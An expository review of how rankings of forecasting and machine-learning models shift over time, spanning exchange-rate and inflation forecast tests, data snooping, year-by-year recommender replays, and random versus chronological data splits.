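Rossi compared random-walk and interest-rate-parity forecasts of the pound-dollar rate one month ahead, from 1973 onwards. The random walk had the lower mean squared error on average, 0.0245 against 0.0249, but standard tests found no significant difference. (These figures are probably root mean squared errors. A mean squared error of 0.0245 would imply typical misses of 16% a month, which is beyond the range of Rossi's chart in either direction.) The fluctuation test, however, found that interest-rate parity did better than the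 random walk in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

Whether anyone would have made smaller errors with interest-rate parity in those years is less clear. The random walk is a special case of the parity model, with the coefficients set to zero, and the larger model is at a disadvantage because it has to estimate them. Rossi therefore uses a correction from Clark and West. If the exchange rate changes by y and the parity model predicts f, the random walk's squared error minus the parity model's is

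y² − (y − f)² = 2yf − f².

The correction adds f² back, which leaves 2yf. This is positive whenever the forecast gets the direction right, even if it overshoots badly. If the pound rises by 1% and the forecast was a 3% rise, the parity model's squared error is 4 and the random walk's is 1, yet the corrected difference is 6 in favour of parity. The correction makes sense for an economist testing whether interest rates contain any information about exchange rates, but someone who has to use the forecasts cares about the actual errors.

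Martins and Perron repeated Giacomini and Rossi's exchange-rate comparisons with a correction for carry-over between months, and the result for the pound depended on that correction. The fluctuation test was barely significant in favour of the random walk on the actual squared errors, but barely significant in favour of parity on the corrected ones. For the German mark, none of the tests found anything significant.

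They applied their own tests to the corrected figures for the pound and found a highly significant change in September 1990. On average, the corrected difference was 0.0002 in parity's favour before that date and 0.00004 against it afterwards. But the earlier average had a t-statistic of only 0.33, so they concluded that parity hadn't significantly beaten the random walk in any part of the record. These results are hard to reconcile, because a t-statistic of 0.33 implies a standard error of about 0.0006 for the earlier average, more than twice the size of the shift. The relation between interest rates and the pound may well have changed around 1990, but these results are weak evidence of a change in which model forecast better.

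### Inflation and growth

A single forecaster's opposite errors can also cancel out, so a test may miss a change in the level of performance as well as in the ranking. Rossi looked at two-quarters-ahead forecasts of American inflation from the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and then too much for about two decades after 1980.

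The standard check for such bias fits the equation

forecast error = α + β × forecast + noise

to the whole record and tests whether α and β are both zero, as they should be if the errors are unpredictable. It found nothing wrong, with p-values of 0.81 for the Federal Reserve and 0.80 for the survey, because the positive errors of one period offset the negative errors of the other. When Rossi ran the same check in rolling windows, with a suitably higher threshold, both sets of forecasts failed it.

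Squared errors can't cancel this way, so the RMSE would have included the errors from both periods but not shown their direction. Rossi links the low forecasts of the 1970s to oil-price shocks that nobody could have foreseen, so the result doesn't mean that the forecasters were careless.

Forecasts of economic growth lost accuracy more suddenly. According to Rossi, three-quarters-ahead forecasts from the survey and the Federal Reserve were roughly accurate from 2003 to 2007, then badly underestimated the recession. The survey underestimated the fall by more than the Federal Reserve did, but the Federal Reserve was less accurate during the recovery, when it was too optimistic. Their ranking would then have reversed, though Rossi shows this only in a chart covering one recession and doesn't test it.

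Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, found a much clearer reversal in forecasts of British inflation. They compared a new model, which learns from tens of thousands of individual shop prices a month, with a benchmark that uses only past inflation. They repeatedly refitted both models on a moving window of recent data and forecast inflation from 1 to 24 months ahead. Before 2020, the benchmark was more accurate at all 24 horizons. After 2020, when inflation became volatile, the shop-price model was more accurate at nearly all of them, with the largest gains at long horizons.

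Chen and colleagues also developed a test for this situation. Their scan test searches every stretch of time above a minimum length, at every forecast horizon, for the one where the new model's lead is largest relative to the noise. It doesn't require a window of fixed length, as the fluctuation test does, or assume a single switch, as the one-time reversal test does. Because searching so many stretches will always turn up some large leads, they simulate how large the biggest would be by chance. The test is one-sided, so a significant result indicates that the new model is better for at least one stretch and horizon. In the British data, the test supported adding the shop-price model to the benchmark.

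The pattern is unusually consistent across horizons, and outdated models can't explain it because Chen and colleagues kept retraining both models. However, all 24 horizons cover the same few years and the same episode of high inflation, so they are not 24 separate confirmations. Chen and colleagues conclude that shop-price data help only after large shocks, but their data contain only one shock of this size.

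### Stock returns and data snooping

Researchers have proposed many predictors of the equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets. Welch and Goyal found that most models that had worked in the past, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later did worse than simply predicting the historical average. Pesaran and Timmermann found that oil prices helped to predict share prices during the 1970s but not afterwards.

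Rossi applied the fluctuation test to six predictors, including the ratio of companies' book value to market value and the gap in yield between risky and safe corporate bonds. In yearly data, none of them beat the historical average in any period. Five of the six beat a random walk for a while, the bond-yield gap mainly in the 1950s. Whether any predictor succeeded temporarily therefore depended on the benchmark. The five successes also aren't independent, because all six tests use the same returns and benchmark, and a few bad years for the random walk would make every predictor look good at once.

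Timmermann calls such spells "pockets" of predictability and explains them by competition among investors. In his account, investors discover a method that really does work, but it stops working once others copy it and their trades move prices.

Data snooping is the rival explanation. Rossi illustrates it with a newsletter fraud that the econometrician Halbert White described. The sender tells half of the recipients that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who received the correct prediction. If the sender starts with 1,024 people, after ten weeks one person has received ten correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the eleventh.

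Honest researchers can produce a record of success followed by failure if many of them try different predictors on the same data. Out of 100 useless predictors, about five will pass a test at the 5% level, then do no better than the rest in later data. A real but temporary relation would produce the same pattern. The fluctuation test corrects for looking at many windows in one comparison, but not for making many comparisons. With six independent predictors, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%.

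White and, later, Hansen developed corrections for this wider search. These corrections compare the best model's lead with the largest lead that chance would produce among the same number of models. Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied this approach to calendar effects, such as supposedly better returns in certain months, and found no predictability after the correction.

The two explanations are harder to separate by waiting for new data. Sullivan, Timmermann and White also found that some trading rules stopped working soon after publication, which either explanation would predict. Rossi cites this finding both in support of Timmermann's account and in the discussion of data snooping. A better check is whether a model's advantage returns when the original conditions do, since a lucky result would not be expected to. Chen and colleagues link their model's success to large economic shocks,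 so the next surge in inflation will provide such a check. They also cite economic theory that predicts this link, but the paper they cite for it dates from 2024, after the surge it would explain.

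## Recommender algorithms replayed year by year

Recommender researchers rarely have a record of predictions made at the time, as economists do with published forecasts, but they can build one afterwards from any dataset with dated ratings. They retrain each algorithm at a series of past dates, using only the ratings that existed by then, and score it each time.

Scheidt and Beel did this for six algorithms on ten datasets. The only related work they found covered one or two datasets.

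The algorithms came from LensKit, an open-source library. Most Popular suggests the items with the most ratings. Bias predicts a rating from the overall average, adjusted for how generously the customer rates and how well liked the item is. UserKNN relies on customers with similar tastes, and ItemKNN on items similar to those a customer has already rated. FunkSVD and biasedMF use matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for every customer and every item and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well.

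The data came from MovieLens (a film-rating site run by researchers), Netflix, Amazon and Yelp. Each step of the replay added a year of ratings, or a month for the smallest MovieLens set. At each step, Scheidt and Beel held back the last 20% of each user's ratings as a test set and retrained every algorithm from scratch on the rest. They did this once with settings tuned for nDCG and once with settings tuned for RMSE. The table gives their main results. "New leader" means the best algorithm changed at some point, and the ranges are for the algorithm that was best at the final step.

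| Dataset | Ratings | Steps | Ranking changes by nDCG | Ranking changes by RMSE | nDCG range | RMSE range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100k | 100,000 | 8 | 1 | 2, new leader | 0.174–0.21 | 0.975–1.09 |
| MovieLens 1M | 1 million | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.138–0.143 | 0.87–0.88 |
| MovieLens 10M | 10 million | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0.132–0.246 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Netflix (about half) | 51 million | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.138–0.239 | 0.87–1.09 |
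| Amazon Books | 14.8 million | 18 | 5, new leader | 2 | 0.01–0.016 | 0.98–1.07 |
| Amazon Instant Video | 135,000 | 8 | 5 | over 5, new leader | 0.102–0.284 | 0.95–1.09 |
| Amazon Toys | 878,000 | 14 | over 5, new leader | over 5, new leader | 0.012–0.096 | 0.71–1.05 |
| Amazon Music | 579,000 | 17 | over 5 | over 5, new leader | 0.004–0.06 | 0.85–1.26 |
| Amazon Electronics | 3.6 million | 14 | over 5 | over 5, new leader | 0.012–0.09 | 0.77–1.2 |
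| Yelp | 192,000 | 8 | 3 | 4, new leader | 0.044–0.09 | 0.95–1.2 |

### Scores that moved together

Scheidt and Beel report that performance changed over time on 90% of the datasets. They didn't define how large a change had to be to count, but the exception is presumably MovieLens 1M, where the best algorithm's scores barely changed. On Amazon Music, the best algorithm's highest nDCG was fifteen times its lowest. They write that performance varied by less than 10% on all three MovieLens datasets, but their table shows 17% for nDCG on the smallest and 46% on the largest.

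Some of these changes reversed. On MovieLens 10M, the algorithms' RMSE was between 0.81 and 0.85 in the first year, worsened for five years to between 0.85 and 0.91, and then improved to between 0.80 and 0.86.

However, Scheidt and Beel found no evidence of one algorithm improving while another got worse, as in Beel's invented example. In 90% of cases the algorithms' scores developed in roughly the same way. They gave no measure of how similar the curves were, so this figure rests on their judgement. The finding still deserves as much weight as their positive ones, and it went against the concern that prompted the study. It also makes sense, because all six algorithms learn from the same ratings and face the same test cases. If a year brings many new customers with short histories, every algorithm has less information about them.

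Rankings can still change when every score falls, if the leader's falls faster than a rival's.

### Where the ranking changed

Scheidt and Beel report that the ranking changed on 60% of the datasets, mostly in the early steps. Their table shows at least one change on nine of the ten datasets by either metric, so the 60% must be based on a narrower criterion. It could refer to the six datasets where the nDCG ranking changed at least three times, or to the six where the RMSE leader changed.

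The top-ranked algorithm by nDCG changed on only two of the ten datasets, Amazon Books and Amazon Toys. On Amazon Music and Amazon Electronics, the nDCG ranking changed more than five times, but first place stayed the same. By RMSE, the top-ranked algorithm changed on six datasets. One likely reason is that the algorithms' RMSEs tend to be close together, so small changes can reorder them.

Amazon Toys is the only dataset where the leader changed on both metrics. In the first year, Most Popular had the best nDCG and the Bias algorithm was second. The next year, ItemKNN was best and Bias was second from last. The order kept changing until the tenth year, then stayed the same for the last five. Meanwhile, nDCG fell from 0.02–0.09 to 0.001–0.01. The ranking settled only after all six algorithms had become very poor at putting the right toys near the top of a list.

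The replay design may have contributed to Most Popular's fall, because by 2014 the algorithm was counting ratings from the previous 14 years. As Sun points out, a real popularity chart usually covers a recent period, such as the past week, and a single ranking over ten years of data ignores how popularity changes. Ranking toys by only the past year's ratings might have reduced the decline.

On Netflix, the ranking of algorithms changed during the first three steps and then stayed the same, but on each metric one algorithm led throughout. RMSE improved for every algorithm, from between 1.09 and 1.24 in the first year to between 0.86 and 0.93 in 2005. Early RMSE scores would therefore have identified the best algorithm but badly overstated its later error. The best algorithm by RMSE kept improving, while the best by nDCG had mixed results and declined at the end.

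### A replication in Siegen

In 2025, Kühn and Wunderlich, two students at the University of Siegen, repeated part of the study as a course project, *A Replication & Reproduction of "Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems"*. They started from Scheidt and Beel's published code and scored the algorithms by nDCG and recall (the share of relevant items that appear on the list), leaving out RMSE to save computing time.

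On the three original datasets retested, the nDCG ranking changed once on MovieLens 100k and never on MovieLens 1M, the same as in the original study. On Amazon Instant Video it changed 18 times, compared with 5 originally, and the top-ranked algorithm changed twice, compared with never originally.

The Instant Video results aren't a clean comparison. The original paper lists 135,000 ratings, but the file at the address it cites now contains 583,933, and Kühn and Wunderlich couldn't tell whether Scheidt and Beel had used a subset or the file had grown. The two counts of ranking changes may also follow different rules. Eight yearly steps allow only seven transitions between rankings, so a total of 18 must include several swaps within a single transition.

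The replication shows how algorithms whose scores all fall can still change rank, because they fall at different rates. On Instant Video, UserKNN's nDCG fell by 97% over the years, from 0.066 to 0.002, while biasedMF's fell by 88% and Most Popular's by 75%.

They then applied the method to five new datasets and added three algorithms, one of which recommends at random. The ranking changed at least a little on all five datasets, and the top-ranked algorithm changed on two. nDCG generally declined from early to late steps.

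| New dataset | Ratings | Yearly steps | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Subscription Boxes | 16,200 | 5 | No |
| ModCloth (clothing) | 100,000 | 6 | No |
| MovieTweetings (20% sample) | 920,000 | 9 | No |
| Amazon Beauty | 370,000 | 12 | Yes |
| Amazon Magazine Subscriptions | 90,000 | 17 | Yes |

Scheidt and Beel suggested that larger datasets give more stable results. The new datasets don't support this. The ranking was fairly stable on the smallest one, Subscription Boxes, but fluctuated considerably on Amazon Beauty, which has more than 20 times as many ratings. Kühn and Wunderlich make the same point using Magazine Subscriptions, the least stable of the five. They call it their largest dataset, but it only covers the longest period and has the second-fewest ratings. Size doesn't explain the original results well either. Amazon Electronics, with 3.6 million ratings, had more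 than five ranking changes by each metric, while MovieLens 100k had one or two.

Kühn and Wunderlich suggest that sparsity or data quality may matter more than size. The number of steps may also matter, since a ranking checked 17 times has more chances to change than one checked five times. In the new data, the leader changed only in the two datasets with the most steps. But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because MovieLens 10M had 14 steps and only one change.

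The replication had other problems. The published code for tuning algorithms on nDCG loaded the settings file meant for RMSE. Kühn and Wunderlich couldn't tell which file had produced the published results, so they switched to the nDCG file. They ran each new experiment three times with the same random seed, which should make runs identical, but the results still varied noticeably.

The two studies' scores differ even on MovieLens 1M, where both used the same data and found no ranking changes. The best algorithm's nDCG was about 0.14 in the original and between 0.18 and 0.19 in the replication. Differences in settings or software apparently affected the scores far more than three years of extra data did.

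### Time or more data

In these replays, every later step also has more data, so a curve that rises from 2000 to 2010 could mean that customers became more predictable, or just that the algorithm had more ratings to learn from. Beel knew this, but argued that nobody knows all the variables that affect an algorithm and that time is a useful aggregate of them. That is reasonable for describing the past, but the distinction matters for predicting the future, because more data eventually makes little difference to a large service, while its customers' tastes can keep changing.

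The amount of data can change scores even when time is not a factor. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (Abdou, 2026) removed the dates from 11 large datasets and drew samples of 100,000 to 100 million ratings. Across ten combinations of algorithm and software, nDCG usually rose with sample size, and the largest sample gave the best score in about three-quarters of cases. Changing tastes can't explain this, because each sample mixes ratings from the whole period.

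More data can also change the ranking, since algorithms don't benefit from it equally. *Optimal Dataset Size for Recommender Systems* (2025) found that algorithms' performance diverged as the training set grew, and that some kept most of their performance on a small part of the data. *Green Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that for one group of algorithms, cutting MovieLens 100k to half its size roughly halved the average nDCG. As a service grows, an algorithm from that group may overtake one that needs little data, even if customers' preferences stay the same. This could explain why so many of the ranking changes Scheidt and Beel found came early, when the datasets were growing fastest in relative terms.

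On most of the Amazon datasets, nDCG fell as the data grew, the opposite of what Abdou usually saw. Extra data helped less on Amazon in Abdou's experiments too, but a smaller benefit can't by itself explain a fall, so something else must have outweighed it. The growing catalogue is a plausible cause, because more products compete for the same few places on a list.

In *CVTT*, Andronov and Kolesnikov (2022) trained four recommender algorithms on Amazon films, MovieLens 20M and Yelp, using either all earlier data or only the most recent one, three or five periods. They tested all versions on the same period. Training on all earlier data gave the best results in only two of the 12 combinations of algorithm and dataset.

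This seems to contradict Abdou's result, but the two studies added different data. Abdou's larger samples add ratings from the same mix of dates as the test cases, while Andronov and Kolesnikov's longer histories add older ratings, which may reflect tastes that customers no longer have. Together, the studies suggest that more data helps when it resembles future cases, and that old data often doesn't resemble them enough. However, Andronov and Kolesnikov kept only users and items with activity in every period, which on Amazon left 6,135 of 889,000 users. These users have plenty of recent ratings, so dropping their old ones may do less harm than dropping a typical customer's.

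### Test ratings from years ago

At each step, Scheidt and Beel test on the last 20% of each user's ratings so far, so their test sets include old ratings as well as recent ones. For a customer who left in 2001, the test ratings date from 2001 at every later step. The score for 2010 is therefore partly an average over the previous years.

Suppose a shop gains the same number of customers every year, and each customer stays for one year and gives the same number of ratings. After ten years, only a tenth of the test ratings come from the latest year, and the rest were already in last year's test set. If algorithm B is ahead by 0.10 on the newest customers and A is ahead by 0.02 on everyone else, A still leads overall by 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.008, so the replay would not show that B has overtaken A on the newest customers.

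The ranking would therefore tend to stabilize in later steps even if relative performance kept changing among new customers. Scheidt and Beel attribute the late stability to larger datasets, but the overlap between test sets could also produce it.

MovieLens 1M is an extreme case. *Temporal Models in Recommender Systems* (Campos Soto, 2011) found that all 6,040 users joined during 2000 and rated an average of 166 films each, about 120 of them on their first day. The first of the four yearly steps therefore already included at least 70% of the data. It's not surprising that the scores hardly moved and the ranking never changed, and this is weak evidence about whether the algorithms would have kept their order with new users.

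Holding back each user's last ratings also causes temporal leakage, which a common cut-off date avoids. In *Time to Split*, the choice between these two splits changed the ranking on most datasets.

### Crossings that chance could produce

Neither Scheidt and Beel nor Kühn and Wunderlich tested whether their crossings were larger than chance would produce. This matters most at the smallest steps, which could have as few as 500 ratings, leaving about 100 for testing. Suppose two algorithms have RMSEs near 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the gap between their RMSEs, by the formula from Harvey and colleagues, is then about 0.04 with 100 independent test ratings and about 0.00014 with the roughly ten million in the last Netflix step. An algorithm whose RMSE is truly lower by 0.02 would often score worse at the small step, but practically never at the large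 one.

Six algorithms make 15 pairs, and any pair can swap order at each step, so some of the early changes are probably noise. Noise is a third explanation for why the rankings changed mostly at the start, besides the rapid growth in data and real changes in behaviour. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Large test sets don't remove the randomness in tuning. Scheidt and Beel tried only a few settings per algorithm at each step. They acknowledged that this might miss the best settings, but considered it good enough for comparing trends. However, if an algorithm gets poor settings at one step, its score will dip and then recover, which can add two crossings to the count.

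The economists' fluctuation test would be hard to apply here because there are only 4 to 18 steps and each step reuses most of the previous data. Resampling the users at each step and retraining with several random seeds would give a rough margin of error for each gap.

### Replays with a common cut-off date

Some replays test only on ratings made after the training period. In *Temporal Collaborative Filtering With Adaptive Neighbourhoods*, Lathia, Hailes and Capra (2009) used five samples of 60,000 Netflix users. Starting 500 days into the data, they trained on all ratings so far, predicted the next week's ratings, moved forward a week and repeated this 250 times. They compared a bias model with nearest-neighbour models that used the 20, 35 or 50 most similar neighbours.

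The bias model was the most accurate at two-thirds of the updates, and a nearest-neighbour model was the most accurate at the rest. The bias model had the lowest error at the end, but the models ranked differently early on. Overall accuracy began to decline after about the 50th update, even though the training data kept growing.

Their metric makes this hard to compare with other studies. In Lathia, Hailes and Capra (2009), in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Over Time*, they define it as

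time-averaged RMSE at t = √(sum of squared errors on all predictions up to t / number of those predictions).

Like any all-time average, it can miss a short crossing completely. The weekly errors may have crossed more often than the published curves do.

Lathia and his colleagues also found that some techniques that improved accuracy on a fixed Netflix test set made it worse in the weekly replay. The static ranking and the ranking over time therefore disagreed on the dataset the field then used to compare algorithms. Lathia's subsequent thesis, *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Over Time* (2010), proposed systems that switch between algorithms over time. According to Scheidt and Beel, this improved performance, which suggests that at least some of the changes in ranking lasted long enough to be useful.

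To remove the effect of growing training data, Campos Soto trained each algorithm only once, on MovieLens 1M ratings from before 15 June 2001, and scored it on 21 later intervals of 30 days.

The RMSE curves again moved together, with most algorithms doing worse in the same intervals. None showed a major loss of accuracy, even more than a year after training. Matrix factorisation had the lowest error in most intervals. This is useful support for Scheidt and Beel's negative result because the design did not use growing datasets or old test ratings, as theirs did.

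Campos Soto also ran significance tests, which is rare in this literature. Matrix factorisation was significantly more accurate than the nearest-neighbour model in four of his five samples over the whole 624 days, but in only two over the first 30 days. Each sample contains 400 of the same 500 or so users, so the five results are far from independent. He didn't test the individual months in which matrix factorisation lost its lead, so those losses may have been due to chance.

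The choice of metric affected the results more than the date did. Recommending popular films beat every other algorithm when the score was based on the first five recommendations on each list instead of predicted ratings. The time since training also seemed to affect these lists more than it affected rating errors. These results come from 504 users, about 8% of those in the dataset, who were still rating films long after they joined, and their tastes may have been unusually steady.

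*User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand, 2025) is the longest replay with a common date. It used data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books, to test four algorithms on successive two-month periods from 2009 to 2017, training them on the two years before each period. The algorithms generally ranked in the same order, with a few inversions: matrix factorisation, ItemKNN, BPR (which learns from pairs of items), and recommending the most popular books. Their scores fluctuated noticeably, and the gap between the better and worse algorithms seemed to widen.

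This is better evidence for a stable ranking than the late steps of Scheidt and Beel's replay, because it has about 50 test periods that don't overlap. However, it covers a single site, and the four algorithms differ enough in quality that chance was unlikely to change their order. Although every window covered two years, later windows held many more ratings because Goodreads grew throughout the decade, so the widening gap could be another effect of data size.

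Andronov and Kolesnikov's replay, which also used common dates, hints that the same change can affect algorithms differently. Scores stayed roughly level in most of their comparisons, but in one, new data significantly shifted the scores of three algorithms and had no visible effect on the fourth, a neural network.

Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, created such a change on purpose. Using two years of Goodreads data, they gave half of the books in the second year new labels, so that the algorithms would treat them as new books. They then measured how much retraining on the second year raised the share of users whose held-back book from that year appeared among an algorithm's 20 suggestions. The share rose by 28 percentage points for two of the algorithms, one based on matrix factorisation and one on a neural network,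 but by only 18 for a nearest-neighbour method. With 1,488 users, that difference is about 150 people, too many to explain by the choice of users alone. The first two algorithms differ from each other by about ten people, which could easily be chance.

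## Random splits against chronological splits

Repeating an evaluation year by year takes a lot of computing, so most benchmarks split their data only once, either at random or by date. Several research groups have evaluated the same models on the same data with different splits to see whether the ranking changes. Leakage from a random split often makes scores too high, but it changes the ranking only if some models gain more than others.

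### Eight industrial tables

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of split on tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a fact about it. They first examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks. They judged that 53 of those without other faults might change over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a chronological split.

They therefore put together eight dated tables, four from public competitions and four from the production systems of a large technology company. The tasks include predicting Moscow house prices, loan defaults, temperatures, and how long a restaurant will take to cook an order. The tables have between 98 and 1,026 columns, while most of the older datasets had fewer than 60.

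Rubachev and colleagues tested four models on both random and chronological splits. The first, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The second is a plain neural network. The third, MLP-PLR, is a neural network that first expands each number in the table into a list of numbers. The fourth, TabR, is a retrieval model, which looks up similar rows in the training data and uses their labels to make its prediction.

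For each table, the experiment used three chronological splits, made by sliding a window along the record, and three shuffled splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. Every model was run with 15 random seeds, and the results were averaged over the seeds and the three splits of each type.

Scores were generally worse on the chronological splits and usually varied more between seeds. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks also shrank on six of the eight tables. TabR did better on the random splits, where it beat the plain neural network on cooking times and insurance sales, and beat XGBoost on temperatures. On the benchmark's standard chronological split, the plain network had the lower error on cooking times, 0.4820 against TabR's 0.4828, a small gap but larger than the variation between seeds.

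Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may exploit temporal leakage in the shuffled data. Suppose a snowstorm delays every courier in a city one evening. After shuffling, most of that evening's deliveries are in the training set, and a model that can identify them will predict the rest well. A retrieval model searches for such rows directly. In a chronological split, the training data contain no deliveries from the evenings in the test set. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they also mention that XGBoost may just handle changing data less well.

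The chronological scores may also be lower because the later months were harder to predict. The chronological test rows come only from the end of the window, while the shuffled ones come from all of it.

XGBoost kept a smaller lead in most cases. On the standard chronological splits, its average rank over the eight tables was 2.9, compared with 3.8 for MLP-PLR and 6.0 for TabR. Only a combination of several MLP-PLR networks ranked better. Someone who chose XGBoost based on shuffled data would have overestimated its advantage but still made a good choice, and a better one than TabR.

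### Other reasons for a different ranking

TabReD's chronological splits changed how the models were trained as well as how they were tested. Developers hold out a validation set to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. TabReD used the latest data before the test period for this, so the models learned only from older rows.

In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept TabReD's test sets and changed only how the earlier data were split between training and validation. Choosing the validation rows at random raised scores, most of all for retrieval models, and moved the ranking of models closer to the usual one on benchmarks with undated data. Leakage from the test period can't explain this, because every test row was still later than all the training rows. Cai and Ye attribute the improvement to a shorter gap between training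 and test data and a less biased validation set. At least part of the retrieval models' poor result in TabReD therefore came from how they were trained.

*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on a much larger set of 142 datasets. For tables where the task is to predict the future, it uses a test period that suits the application, then repeatedly moves the cut-off date back to get several chronological splits. The paper focuses mainly on tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and can make predictions for a new table without further training. These models did worse than well-tuned traditional ones on the tables split by date, which might suggest that they cope badly with change over time.

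The size of the tables explains most of this. Of the dated tables, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and foundation models did poorly on large tables of any kind. Once the analysis controlled for size and other features, the effect of dates was no longer significant.

Comparisons between TabReD and older benchmarks have the same problem. Retrieval models beat the plain neural network on an older benchmark and lost to it on TabReD, but TabReD's tables also have far more columns, many of them closely related or uninformative. Rubachev and colleagues name both time and these extra columns as possible causes. Splitting the same table both randomly and chronologically gives better evidence about the effect of time because the columns stay the same.

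*Beyond IID* also shows how much an unsuitable split can distort a ranking, though its example involves groups instead of dates. If a model has to work in new hospitals, for instance, each hospital's records should all be in the training set or all in the test set. On two datasets with such groups, the rankings from random and grouped splits had a Kendall's tau of only 0.49 and 0.60, so they disagreed on about a quarter and a fifth of the model pairs, respectively.

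A random split is sometimes the right choice. An investigator searching last year's transactions for fraud can use transactions from before and after each suspicious one, so a random split matches the task, and a chronological split would underestimate the model's performance. A bank that wants to block fraudulent payments as they happen needs a chronological split.

### Recommending items before they exist

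When a recommender's training data include later ratings, it can suggest things that weren't available at the time. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, measured this by adding later data one year at a time. They used ten years of data from each of MovieLens, Yelp, Amazon music and Amazon electronics. They trained the models first on years one to five, then on years one to six, and so on up to year ten. Every run was tested on the final actions of users who left during year five.

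The study tested four recommenders: BPR, NeuMF, SASRec and LightGCN. NeuMF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, SASRec predicts a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones, and LightGCN passes information along the links between users and the items they chose.

All four models recommended future items, meaning items that had not yet been released at the time of the test case. Ji and colleagues treated an item as released when it received its first rating. After training on all ten years of data, NeuMF made 61,860 recommendations for the Yelp test cases, and 5,205 of them (8%) were businesses that nobody had yet reviewed. On Amazon music, 12% of SASRec's recommendations were future items, but on MovieLens, only four of BPR's more than 63,000 recommendations were. A future item always counts as a wrong answer because the user couldn't have chosen it, so leakage can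 lower a score as well as raise it.

The scores moved in both directions. Ji and colleagues measured the hit rate, the share of test cases in which the model's 20 suggestions included the user's actual choice. Adding later data raised NeuMF's hit rate on Amazon music by 40% to 66%, depending on how many years they added. On Amazon electronics, the change ranged from a fall of 38% to a rise of 14%.

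The ranking changed on all four datasets. The tau values in the table compare the first run with the last and are calculated from the ranks Ji and colleagues published.

| Dataset | Test cases | Best model, trained on years 1–5 | Best model, trained on years 1–10 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 3,171 | SASRec | SASRec | 0.00 |
| Yelp | 3,093 | LightGCN | LightGCN | 0.67 |
| Amazon music | 829 | LightGCN | BPR | 0.33 |
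| Amazon electronics | 652 | LightGCN | LightGCN | 0.33 |

On MovieLens, SASRec stayed first while the other three models ended up in reverse order. On Amazon electronics, BPR took first place when the training data ran to year eight, then lost it. The winner changed at some point on two of the four datasets.

Some of these swaps may be due to chance. A model with a 3% hit rate on the 652 electronics cases would have only about 20 hits, with a standard error of more than four. Ji and colleagues averaged three seeds per run but didn't test whether the differences in rank were significant. They also retuned the models for each run, which adds randomness.

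They also tested whether leakage changes the recommendations themselves. They trained two of the models with fixed settings and seven different seeds. Adding later data changed the recommendation lists by more than the seeds alone could explain, and the difference tended to grow with each added year.

As in Scheidt and Beel's replay, each added year also made the training set larger. On Amazon music, it grew from 18,283 actions to 114,004, so NeuMF may have improved because it had six times as much data. Training sets of equal size would separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its dates. The first run also had some leakage, since it included all of year five, even for users who left early that year.

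Ignoring dates can also make a simple baseline look too weak. Sun cites an earlier MovieLens experiment in which recommending films popular at the time, instead of those with the most ratings in the whole training set, raised the score by at least 70%. A complicated model that narrowly beats the usual popularity baseline might lose to this more realistic one.

### The timeline scheme

A single cut-off date prevents this leakage, but Ji and colleagues don't think it is enough. If the test period is short, it may contain too few cases. If it is long, tastes and popular items change while the model stays the same. They propose a timeline scheme instead:

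1. Sort all user actions by date.
2. Set some of them aside as test cases, for example at random or by taking each user's last action.
3. Give the model the remaining actions in order, so that it keeps learning.
4. At each test case, ask the model for recommendations based only on what it has learned so far and the items available at that moment.

In the strictest version, each action is first a test case and then a training example. Researchers who study data streams call this prequential evaluation. A looser version works like Lathia's weekly replay of the Netflix data.

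The timeline scheme spreads the test cases over the whole record, so an evaluator can plot the scores over time as well as average them. But it requires the model to learn step by step. Many published recommenders train on the whole dataset at once, so they would need repeated retraining. In Sun's survey of 88 papers, 17 used a single cut-off date and only four used a sliding window. Ji and colleagues didn't run their four models under the timeline scheme, so they don't show how much it would change the ranking.

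### One cut-off date is still one number

A chronological split gives each model a single score that depends on the cut-off date, so it would miss a crossing like the one in Beel's invented example even without leakage. The score is also an average over the test period, which can hide changes within it. In TabReD, a neural network's errors tended to rise during the test period for house prices and insurance sales, but fell for loan defaults.

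Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019), in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, studied how much the time period matters for five methods that learn from some software projects and predict which parts of others contain bugs. Researchers often test such methods by cross-validation, which repeatedly swaps the training and test data without regard to dates. With three releases from 2008, 2009 and 2010, there are six ways to train on one and test on another. Three of these use a later release to predict bugs in an earlier one, which Bangash and colleagues call "time-travel".

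They instead sorted the releases into periods and always trained on earlier periods than they tested on. The training and test windows each had either fixed or growing length, which gave four combinations. They also left a gap of one period between training and test data, because people often discover bugs long after a release. A file that seems free of bugs in 2009 may turn out to have one in 2010, so its 2009 label can contain later information. A cut-off based only on release dates wouldn't prevent this leakage.

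The methods' scores varied with the period on several metrics, which is evidence that the level of a score can change even with a chronological split. Bangash and colleagues conclude that researchers should limit their claims to the period they tested, since those claims might not hold for the next release.

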